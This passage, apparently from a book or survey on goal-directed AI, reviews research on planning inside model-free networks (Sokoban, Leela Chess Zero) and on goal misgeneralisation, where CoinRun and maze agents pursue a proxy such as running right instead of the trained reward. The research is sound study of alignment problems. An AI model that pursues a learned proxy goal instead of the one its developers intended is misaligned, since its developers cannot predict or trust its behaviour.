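Researchers often use "goal-directed" and "model-based" interchangeably, in line with the usual theory, which *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* sets out. One could turn this theory into a definition, so that an agent counts as goal-directed exactly when it chooses by consulting a model of what its actions lead to. The definition is attractive for the study of AI because it excludes Rohin Shah's twitching robot, which maximises some utility function over histories but predicts nothing.

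The definition has to apply to the trained agent rather than its training algorithm. Otherwise, Wang and colleagues' network would count as habitual whatever it computed. This makes the definition hard to use, because the impostors show that an agent's choices may not reveal whether it has a model. The definition also classifies the second impostor awkwardly. This learner tracks which colour is being rewarded, responds sensibly to every change it was built for and gets as much reward as a planner. If an agent counted as goal-directed when its behaviour is best predicted by asking what would achieve its goal, this learner would qualify, at least until the transitions changed.

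A yes-or-no definition also fits poorly with the evidence that planning comes in degrees. Daw and colleagues' participants mixed the two strategies, and Miller and colleagues suggest that goal-directed decisions lie on a continuum according to how much they depend on a model.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that a model-free agent can have intentions even though it doesn't plan. On a legal definition they discuss, someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe that an action might bring it about and act because of that belief. The definition doesn't mention planning. Philosophers also accept that people do habitual things intentionally, such as changing gear while driving. Ashton and Franklin suggest that the agent's reward function could provide the desire that the definition requires.

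That last step is weak, because an agent need not want or represent the reward that shaped it. A stored-value learner that keeps pressing for worthless tokens is hard to describe as acting on a belief about what the tokens will bring. The philosophical account of habit that Ashton and Franklin draw on also requires an intention that the person could consciously recall, and a stored-value learner has no obvious equivalent. Ashton and Franklin are right, though, that people use "goal-directed" for much behaviour that involves no planning.

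We also can't infer an agent's goal from the fact that it has a model, because a planner may not value the outcomes its trainers rewarded. To forecast its behaviour, it is more useful to know which changes it can adjust to without new trial and error. The second impostor adjusts within a few trials when the reward moves to a different colour, but not when the symbols start leading to different colours. A planner with an accurate model adjusts to both changes, and a value-free habit adjusts to neither.

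## A Sokoban network that learned to plan

Researchers could not tell from choices alone whether the networks on the two-step task planned, but they can learn more by looking inside a network. The network studied most closely in this way plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Its training was model-free, yet it works out moves in advance, and researchers can read and alter those moves in its internal activity.

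### A puzzle with irreversible moves

Sokoban is played on a grid of floor squares and walls. In the version most researchers use, the player must move four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 area. The player pushes a box by walking into it and cannot pull it. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) gave their agents a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.01 for each step. Each attempt was limited to 120 steps. Suppose two boxes remain. One is next to a target at the mouth of a narrow corridor, and the other box and its target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns 1 at once but blocks the corridor. If the agent then wanders until time runs out, its total is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2.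 If it moves the near box aside first and finishes the level in 40 steps, its total is 1 + 1 + 10 − 0.4 = 11.6.

An agent that played this one level many times could learn the right first move from stored values. But Guez and colleagues trained their agent on 900,000 levels and tested it on new ones, whose layouts it had never seen.

### A network that benefits from waiting

Their best all-round network has a memory shaped like the board, so each square has its own set of activations, the numbers that the network computes as it runs. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before every move, and its activations carry over to the next move. Its designers gave it no rules of Sokoban and no procedure for simulating moves.

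The training algorithm adjusts the policy directly, much as in the two-score example at the start, but here the network also estimates the return it will get. The algorithm multiplies each change by the actual return minus this estimate. If the estimate is 8, a return of 10 makes the actions taken more likely, and a return of 6 makes them less likely.

Guez and colleagues tested whether the agent acts as a planner would, an approach they called behaviourist. After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for a network with a built-in simulator. When they added boxes, up to seven in total, the agent's performance fell by only 3.5%.

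The most suggestive result is that the agent solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty when Guez and colleagues forced it to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board did not change during the wait, so the agent learned nothing new about it. An agent that relied on a table of stored values would choose the same move however long it waited.

Still, more computation might improve a complicated rule of thumb that predicts nothing, so this behaviour does not settle the matter.

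### Reading a plan from the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define planning by what happens inside the agent. An agent plans if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

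The definition does not require a separate model of the environment. The third condition is needed because a network can represent a good line of play and then do something else, as a chess network sometimes does.

Bush and colleagues trained their own copy of the network and looked for two pieces of information about every square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Nobody can read these facts off the board, because they depend on what the agent goes on to do.

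The researchers looked for them using linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from a network's activations. Here, each probe took one layer's 32 activations for a square, computed a weighted sum for each of the five possible answers, and chose the answer with the highest sum. The researchers fitted the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others.

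A probe can succeed by computing the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by keeping their probes tiny, with 160 weights each, and by training baseline probes on the raw contents of the board. The probes trained on the network's activations did far better. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the input helped the baseline probes a good deal but barely helped the activation probes, which suggests that the network stores each part of its plan at the square it concerns.

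When the probes' answers are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, although an arrow is sometimes missing or wrong. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained another copy of the network for two billion steps and found that a similar probe could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024).

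### Plans that change

For the second condition, Bush and colleagues watched plans develop on levels they had designed. In one level, the network's first plan was to push a box down a short corridor to the nearest target, which would have cut the agent off from another box. Within a few rounds of computation, the plan changed to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, the network at first assigned two boxes to one target, then redirected one of them to a free target.

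The researchers also changed levels during play, which never happened in training. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network found a way round it. When they opened a shortcut by removing a wall, the network took it in three of the five examples they show and kept to the old route in the other two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for improvements.

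These examples were selected, but larger sets of levels also provide evidence. Across 1,000 games in which the agent had to wait for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour grew more accurate during the wait. Bush and colleagues then built levels around the corridor trap described above. The agent solved at least half the levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three steps of waiting to do as well when it was 14 squares long. One would expect this if the network traces a route back from the far end and must reach the entrance before it can detect the trap.

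The agent sometimes takes extra steps that give it time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it often walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though each step reduces the reward by 0.1 in their version of the game. Its plans were worse than usual when it began a circle and improved about 60% faster than at comparable moments. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When they trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, those networks stood still in place of many of the circles.

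When the agent walks in circles, it gives up a little reward for a better plan. Someone inferring preferences from its movements alone might instead conclude that it likes walking in circles or does not mind the penalty for each step. The agent may not weigh reward against planning each time it does this. Using probes, Taufeeque and colleagues found little sign that the network represents being in a circle, so the pacing may be a habit that training favoured because it helps the network plan.

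### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

A probe can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it. To test the third condition, Bush and colleagues altered the network's activations and watched what the agent did. Each probe has a set of weights for each answer, and each set defines a direction in the space of activations. Adding the direction for "never" at a square should make the network represent that square as one it will not use.

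The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to its target. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added "never" to squares along the short route and an arrow pointing along the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random directions of similar size.

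| Layer altered | Agent's path: probe | Agent's path: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, though their success rates varied widely, but the probes' directions did better at every layer. The interventions usually also changed the network's plan for the rest of the level, so they did more than force a single move.

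These levels were simple, with two clear alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues had less success redirecting individual moves on difficult levels. Altering the planned direction of a box changed its movement as intended in 49% of cases, and at least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82%. For the agent's own steps, the figures were 7% and 21%. Many failures involved pushes that would have left a box stuck. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually replaced the poor plan they had imposed with a better one.

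### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of how the network forms its plans. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, each with one activation per square. The researchers found that 59 of these channels represent future movements. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. Some channels represent moves due within about ten steps and others represent later moves, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

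When the researchers erased what these 59 path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10%, and erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41%.

The network builds routes with kernels, small grids of weights that compute a square's new activation from the activations around it. One type of kernel starts a route at each box and each target. A second type extends the routes, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Suppose a box is in column 2 of a row and a target is in column 6, so the agent must push the box right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. In a simplified version of the process, the network first marks column 2, where the box is, and column 5, next to the target. It then extends the route once from each end, marking columns 3 and 4, which completes the route.

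These kernels encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right. The network has therefore learned part of a model of its environment, although it was not explicitly trained to do so.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop a route from growing through them. The same kernels then carry the negative values back along the route and weaken it. In one large level, the network traced a route back from the target to a fork. It continued straight on, because the kernels favour straight lines, until the route reached a wall. The negative activation spread back towards the fork, and the network switched to the other branch, which led to the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network kept the first branch and planned a route through the wall.

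If two good routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress one another at the square where the routes split, so the network soon settles on the route with a slight advantage. When the researchers removed the connections responsible, both routes stayed active. They found the same main components in four other networks they had trained separately.

### What the network values

The network does not fit the earlier description of habit-like control well. It combines the predicted effects of pushes into routes it has never followed, drops those that fail, and acts on the result. A new wall changes its plan before any reward has taught it to avoid the old route. But its flexibility is limited, because its weights encode the effect of a push. If experimenters changed the rules so that boxes slid two squares, the network would probably keep planning for one until they retrained it.

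It is less clear whether the network also evaluates outcomes as an expected utility maximiser would. It estimates the return, but it does not use that estimate to choose moves. The policy and the estimate are separate outputs, so deleting the estimate after training would not change any moves. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably computes the estimate by counting the squares on its planned path, in which case the plan determines the estimate rather than the reverse.

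In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each competing plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. The 2025 study goes further and compares the path activations to a value function, because targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it and the network takes the strongest one. It also presents the network as a proven case of a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning.

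The same study shows how much this internal standard differs from the reward. The network normally chooses short routes, as it should when every step carries a penalty. But Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of that penalty in the path activations. A short route usually wins because its two ends meet sooner. To test this, they set the network's memory so that a route of 13 squares and one of 7 each had two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer one, although the six extra pushes would lose it at least 0.6 in reward. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, the network chose the shorter one.

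The network seems to evaluate plans mostly by whether a route connects a box to a target, and how soon. This meets Bush and colleagues' second condition, which requires only that the agent judge plans by their predicted consequences. But it does not amount to assigning each outcome a value that could be changed separately from the method of reaching it. All targets were worth the same in training, and the kernels start a route from anything that looks like a target. The network can find different ways to reach its goals, but no one has shown that the goals themselves can change.

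A fixed goal is compatible with expected utility theory, which does not require that an agent's utilities can change. But it makes it hard to tell whether an agent evaluates outcomes or has an efficient procedure for reaching a particular kind of outcome. A devaluation test could help, though it would need a new network. Researchers could train the network on levels with red and blue targets and a display showing the current value of each colour, then test it with values it had never seen. If it immediately changed its routes to suit the new values, it would be representing value in a form that could be reassigned.

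No single utility function fits all of the existing network's choices either. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan it picks for no good reason. In one easy level, it tries indefinitely to push two boxes onto the same target. These are probably mistakes in the pursuit of a consistent goal, but the evidence for that comes from the network's plans, not its choices.

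### A puzzle without chance

In Sokoban, the same push on the same board always has the same result. Every plan therefore leads to one certain outcome, and its expected utility is the utility of that outcome. An agent whose utility was the total reward would choose the same plans as one whose utility rose more slowly or more steeply with reward. Because only the order of the outcomes affects the choice, even perfect play would not test the axioms about mixing lotteries or show how the agent handles probabilities.

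A small change to the game would let us measure how the agent weighs risk. Suppose one box remains and finishing the level is worth 11 in total. Each step subtracts 0.1, as in Taufeeque and colleagues' version. A long, safe route takes 40 steps and so yields 7. A short route takes 10 steps and yields 10, but the box may jam on the way, in which case the agent loses 12 by the time limit. If the short route works with probability p, its expected return, without discounting, is 10p − 12(1 − p). This equals 7 when p is about 86%, so an agent that maximises expected reward should take the short route only above that figure. An agent that took it only above 95% would be more cautious than an agent that maximises expected reward. The probability at which the agent switches routes measures its utility for the safe route, just as the gamble between an apple and a citrus fruit measured the utility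 of a banana.

The test would have to use probabilities that were not used in training, as with the changes to the two-step task. Nobody has reported running such a test on this network.

The nearest evidence comes from a simplified Pac-Man, in which the player eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Guez and colleagues used a version where each ghost has a 95% chance of moving at each step, and the same kind of network learned faster and scored higher than the alternatives they tried. In a related version, Bush and colleagues' preliminary probes could predict which squares the agent would visit over the next 16 steps. Its plans seemed to lead to nearby prizes, and it revised large parts of them more often than in Sokoban. Planning this way is sensible when ghosts may spoil a route, but an agent could do it by replanning whenever something changed, without weighting outcomes by their probability.

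## A chess network that finds the winning move and plays another

The Sokoban network usually carries out its plan, but the network inside Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network, often represents a winning line and then favours a different move. When run on the position after each move, it usually gives the player a better chance after the winning one.

Leela's network takes a chess position and produces two main outputs. The policy output gives every legal move a probability. The value output estimates the chances that the player to move will win, draw or lose. Both outputs use the same 15 layers, which keep separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

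### A policy built to guide a search

In normal use, the engine runs a tree search, an explicit form of planning, rather than simply playing the move its policy ranks highest. A hand-written program tries out moves and replies, and the network evaluates the positions they lead to. The search scores each position as the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss, then averages these scores back along the moves that led there. Each score is an expected utility, with a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

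Most positions allow 30 or 40 moves, so the search has to be selective. At each position it follows the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average score so far, P is its policy probability, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves together, and c is a constant.

Suppose c is 2 and the search has made 16 tries. A quiet move with a policy probability of 60% has been tried 15 times and averages 0.1, so its total is 0.1 + 2 × 0.6 × 4/16 = 0.4. A sacrifice with a policy probability of 10% has been tried once and scored 0.7, so its total is 0.7 + 2 × 0.1 × 4/2 = 1.1. The sacrifice has the higher total, so the search tries it next. The policy determines which moves the search tries first, but good results can outweigh it. When the search ends, the engine plays the move it has tried most often.

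Training uses the same kind of search. Leela plays games against itself, and the training algorithm adjusts the value output towards the results of those games and the policy output towards each move's share of the search's visits. If the search made 700 of its 800 visits to one move, the policy's target for that move is 87.5%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same arrangement in a related system, MuZero, as a loop in which search improves the policy and the better policy improves the next search. The policy therefore learns from reward only indirectly, by imitating a search whose evaluations derive from game results.

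### Evidence that the policy looks ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy without any search. They used about 22,500 puzzles, each with a single winning line, that the policy solved and a weaker network did not. They counted each player's turn as a move, so the first and third moves are Leela's and the second is the opponent's reply.

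In their first test, they altered a small detail of a position, for example by removing a pawn, so that the network rated the winning move lower. They then copied the activations from the altered position, one square at a time, into the network's run on the original. Copying the activations for the third move's destination square in one of the middle layers lowered the odds of the correct first move by enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Measured in log-odds, the most influential of the unrelated squares had less than a third of that effect.

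The second test concerned an attention head, a component that passes information between squares. This head often carried information from the square where the third move lands back to the square where the first move lands. When Jenner and colleagues set the single number controlling that link to zero, the odds of the correct move fell sharply in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 links in the same head had much less effect. In the third test, a small probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights.

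Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not say whether the network compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found traces of the fifth move and, more weakly, of the seventh, though the results differed greatly between types of position. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which the policy was split between two good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often raised the probability of starting the other, as we would expect if the network compares the two. But Cruz could not determine whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

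### Forgotten puzzles

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) read a move preference from every layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. Each layer adds its results to a running description of the board. To find out what the network would play after ten layers, for example, they switched off the contributions of the last five and fed the resulting description into the ordinary policy output. This method involves no extra training, so it avoids the risk that a probe learns the answer itself instead of reading it from the network.

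The preferences recovered from the layers were recognisable as chess. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured captures, later ones favoured checks, and the last two favoured the winning sacrifice. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 for the whole network.

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the winning move ranks first after some earlier layer but not in the final output. The network must also give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves in the winning line once the earlier ones have been played, so it can finish the line if someone else makes the first move. They applied Jenner and colleagues' filters to about 900,000 puzzles and found 8,648 forgotten ones, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

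In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice. The winning first move is usually a check or a capture, but in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half (45.6%) end in checkmate. In one of these, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and force mate on the next turn. The capture has a probability of 88% after 13 layers, 31% after 14 and 6% in the final output. The network instead retreats the queen to c8.

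An early layer might favour the right move for a shallow reason. In this example, the capture on f1 already has a 46% probability after the first layer, when the network favours captures in general. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner and colleagues' three tests on the forgotten puzzles, and found the same patterns with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's landing square was again unusually important. In 61.6% of puzzles, cutting the link from it lowered the odds of the winning move more than cutting all the other links in that head. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

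By a stricter criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles that they could test this way. Among those where the winning move still ranked first after the fourteenth layer, cutting the link displaced it in 29.9%, compared with 5.8% for cutting the head's most active other link. These figures are lower bounds, because the information can also travel by other routes. Also cutting a similar link in a second head raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. Look-ahead therefore occurs in most forgotten puzzles, but the tests confirmed that the winning move depended on it in only a minority.

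### A preference for safe play

To find out what overrides the winning move, Sandmann and colleagues used hand-written measures from Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016. These score features of a position such as each king's safety and each side's threats. For every legal move, they calculated how much the move changes each score, then averaged the changes, weighting each move by the probability a layer gave it. The last few layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats over moves that attack.

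They then shifted the activations after the fourteenth layer in a direction that lowers the weight on countering threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the share it solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. It solved 519 puzzles that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved. Shifts in random directions had much less effect.

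With the shift, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the broader set that no layer had solved, so the shift does more than uncover solutions the network had already found. Most winning moves in puzzles are attacking moves, so any push towards attack should help. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the shift just favours captures, checks and sacrifices, and found that reducing the weight on threats helped more than such a preference would explain. They do not know how the network implements its preference for safety.

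A different method gave a similar result on a newer Leela network. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The policy gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a more conservative pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers removed White's own pawn on g2, which seems unrelated to the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. Disabling the feature that registers that pawn had almost the same effect. They concluded that the network had given too much weight to defence.

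### The network's own estimate

Sandmann and colleagues also ran the value output on the position after each legal move. These are the results for the puzzle with the queen capture on f1, with all chances given from Black's point of view:

| Move | Policy probability | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (wins) | 5.8% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Queen to c8 (played) | 37.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 98.9% |
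| Queen to d7 | 24.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| Rook to d7 | 13.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 99.1% |

On the scale the search uses, the winning move is worth about 1 and the move played about −0.99. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the policy's choice. The policy therefore fails to maximise the network's own estimate of how the game will go.

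Risk aversion, which an observer might infer from the moves alone, can't explain the retreat to c8. The capture on f1 has both a higher chance of winning and a lower chance of losing, so every utility function that ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss favours it. Adding a dislike of sacrifices to the utility function doesn't explain the retreat either, because a dislike strong enough to outweigh a near-certain win would also rule out the sacrifices that the network does make. In the broader set, 26% of the puzzles it solved involve a sacrifice.

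Sandmann and colleagues qualify the 97.0% figure. The estimates behind it come from making each move and running the network again on the resulting position. When the network chooses a move, it runs only once, on the current position, and its value output there doesn't indicate a win. At the start of forgotten puzzles, the network estimates a 21.6% chance of winning on average, compared with 63.0% for solved puzzles. After the correct move in forgotten puzzles, the average estimate rises to 75.6%. The two outputs therefore don't contradict each other about the same position, and the network never compares the estimates that would reveal its mistake.

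The low starting estimate also fits the policy's move probabilities. On average, the policy gives the winning move a probability of 16.9%, and the chance of winning after it is 75.7%, so that move contributes about 12.8 percentage points (0.169 × 75.7). The other moves contribute about 10 more. The total, 23.0%, is close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The value output is therefore best understood as a forecast of how the game will go given how the network tends to play, rather than as the value of playing the best move.

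Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* that AlphaZero, whose design Leela follows, is trained with separate terms for its policy and its value, and no term that directly makes the two agree. They trained AlphaZero on three games whose correct outcomes are known: noughts and crosses, a larger version of it, and Connect Four. In one example the policy picked the winning move while the value output predicted a loss, the reverse of Leela's error. The full system could still play perfectly, because the search hid the disagreement.

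### What search does with the same positions

The policy is trained to imitate the search, so the moves it plays on forgotten puzzles could be the ones the search prefers. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search from Leela's training, with its original settings, on each puzzle. On forgotten puzzles, the search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, and the correct move had the most visits in 99.4% of them. If these positions had come up in training, the policy's target would have been the winning move.

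In 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, the fourteenth layer's output is closer to the target than the final output is, by the policy's own training measure. The researchers therefore attribute the error to the network and not to its training objective. The positions most likely never occurred in training. The network seems to have learned a preference for safety that works well in ordinary games and applied it in rare positions where it is wrong.

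They then ran the engine as people normally use it and varied how many positions it could search. They compared the full network with a version whose policy came from the fourteenth layer. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which the engine played the correct first move:

| Positions searched | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
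| Policy from layer 14 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

The last layer makes the forgotten puzzles harder to solve, but these are by definition puzzles that it gets wrong. Without search, the fourteenth layer misses 23.3% of the puzzles that the full network solves. Across both sets, the full network solves 23,601 puzzles without search, and the fourteenth layer solves about 21,900. With eight positions searched, the fourteenth layer does better, solving about 29,800 compared with about 28,200 for the full network, because even a brief search corrects most of the fourteenth layer's mistakes.

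### Which part of the system is the agent

These results support one reply to the 97.0% finding, that the agent is the full engine and the policy is just one of its parts. The policy exists to suggest moves to a search, so it may be wrong to expect it to maximise anything on its own. The full engine predicts positions, evaluates them and chooses accordingly, and it nearly always finds the winning move.

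The engine does fit the mechanistic claim much better than the policy does, but it is not a pure maximiser either. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that the shares of visits in this kind of search approximately maximise

expected value − λ × (distance from the policy)

where the distance measures how far the shares of visits depart from the policy's probabilities. The weight λ eventually shrinks as the search grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

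Suppose the policy gives a safe move a probability of 95% and a sacrifice 5%, and the search values them at 0 and 0.8. When λ is 0.5, the formula gives the safe move about 55% of the visits, so the engine plays it despite its lower value. When λ is 0.1, the sacrifice gets about 88%. With Leela's usual settings and only these two legal moves, λ would be about 0.5 after 8 visits and 0.1 after 300. So a short search balances the policy's probabilities against the estimated values, and a longer one comes closer to maximising value.

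Even then, the engine does not exactly maximise the result of the game. Leela's designers added an optional small bonus for quicker wins to its search. The search also relies on the network's value estimates, which can be wrong. In 49 of the forgotten puzzles, the training search failed to favour the correct move, usually because the value output rated the resulting position as losing.

The reply also depends on people running the network with a search. The policy plays strong chess on its own, but if someone deploys it that way, no search corrects its mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that language models trained to reason may have a similar weakness. Training these models reinforces lines of reasoning that reach a correct answer, but only those the model already produces some of the time. Sandmann and colleagues have not tested this analogy.

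Which part counts as the agent therefore depends on what we want to predict. If we want to forecast Leela's play in a tournament, we should treat the engine as the agent, and its search budget matters as much as its values. The policy's preference for safety matters when we forecast how it plays without search. Varying the amount of search can help test whether an apparent preference belongs to the whole system. Leela's apparent dislike of sacrifices mostly disappears once the search covers a few hundred positions, although the network's weights and its estimates of each position stay the same.

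## CoinRun and the inference of goals from behaviour

The rules of chess define winning, so nobody has to infer from Leela's moves what it was built to do. With a less familiar agent, an observer may have only its behaviour as evidence, and behaviour can mislead. For example, an agent that learned to play the video game CoinRun behaved throughout training in a way that fitted two goals equally well, although its trainers had meant to reward only one of them.

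### A coin that never moved

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. The agent received a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin, which ended the level, and no reward for anything else.

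The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, even though the reward function contained no mistake. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent in a new environment keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on.

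The agent still collects many coins by accident. A follow-up paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent with this training got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and the small difference may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. An observer who only counted coins might have thought it was trying to collect them and often failing.

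When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often in the test, and larger shares helped more. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. In the original levels, seeking the coin and running right would have earned the same reward, so training favoured neither. With 2% of coins moved, an agent that only runs right can lose reward in about 2,000 levels out of 100,000.

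The original agent may still maximise some utility function, such as one that increases with its distance from the start, but that function isn't the reward it was trained on.

### Right, or as far as the wall

The agent's goal in the test could have been to move right or to reach the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues checked this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

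Like the Sokoban network, this one estimates its return, using a separate output called the critic. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, and the agent then moved on to positions with lower estimates. As with Leela, someone who took the value estimates as the agent's utilities would have mispredicted its moves.

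Langosco and colleagues produced similar failures in other games. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow the colour rather than the shape. Another agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and fetching them delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

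These agents differ from ones that are simply lost. To formalise the difference, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is trying to reach a particular square, or it follows a fixed rule for choosing a move from what is in front of it. They tested this on simulated paths in a 20-by-20 grid. When an agent walked reliably to the place where the goal used to be, the method gave a probability of over 99.9% that it was pursuing a goal. When an agent wandered at random until it came upon a memorised route, the probability was about 7%. The method uses only the path, so it tests whether the agent behaves as if it were pursuing a goal.

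### Cheese or corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of these networks. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 squares. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

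They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner divided at some square, so the network had to choose between them. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would have been right that often. A statistical model predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the dividing square to the cheese, and the number of steps from that square to the cheese.

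No utility function over prizes and steps can fully explain the network's choices. One that values both the cheese and the corner and penalises walking could explain why the network goes for the cheese when it is near, but not why straight-line distance helped to predict the choice even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps. Suppose one piece of cheese is 12 steps away around a wall, and another is 12 steps away along a straight corridor. Both offer the same prize for the same effort, but the network is more likely to go for the one behind the wall, because it is closer in a straight line. Adding "looked close" to the outcome would be redescribing it after the fact.

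A habit of heading for the top right, which training had always rewarded, would explain the agent's trips to the corner but not its trips to the cheese. The habit would have to be more than a set of fixed movements, because the network finds its way through mazes it has never seen. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, about halfway through the network, that track where the cheese is. When they replaced the activations in these channels with ones from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's most likely move at the dividing square changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, though this worked much better for some places than others.

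Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. This describes its choices better than a single goal or a habit does, as long as "goal" means only a place the network can reach by different routes. Their experiments show that researchers can move the network's target, but not that the network works out how valuable a target is, because none of them changed what the cheese was worth.

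### Many rewards for one policy

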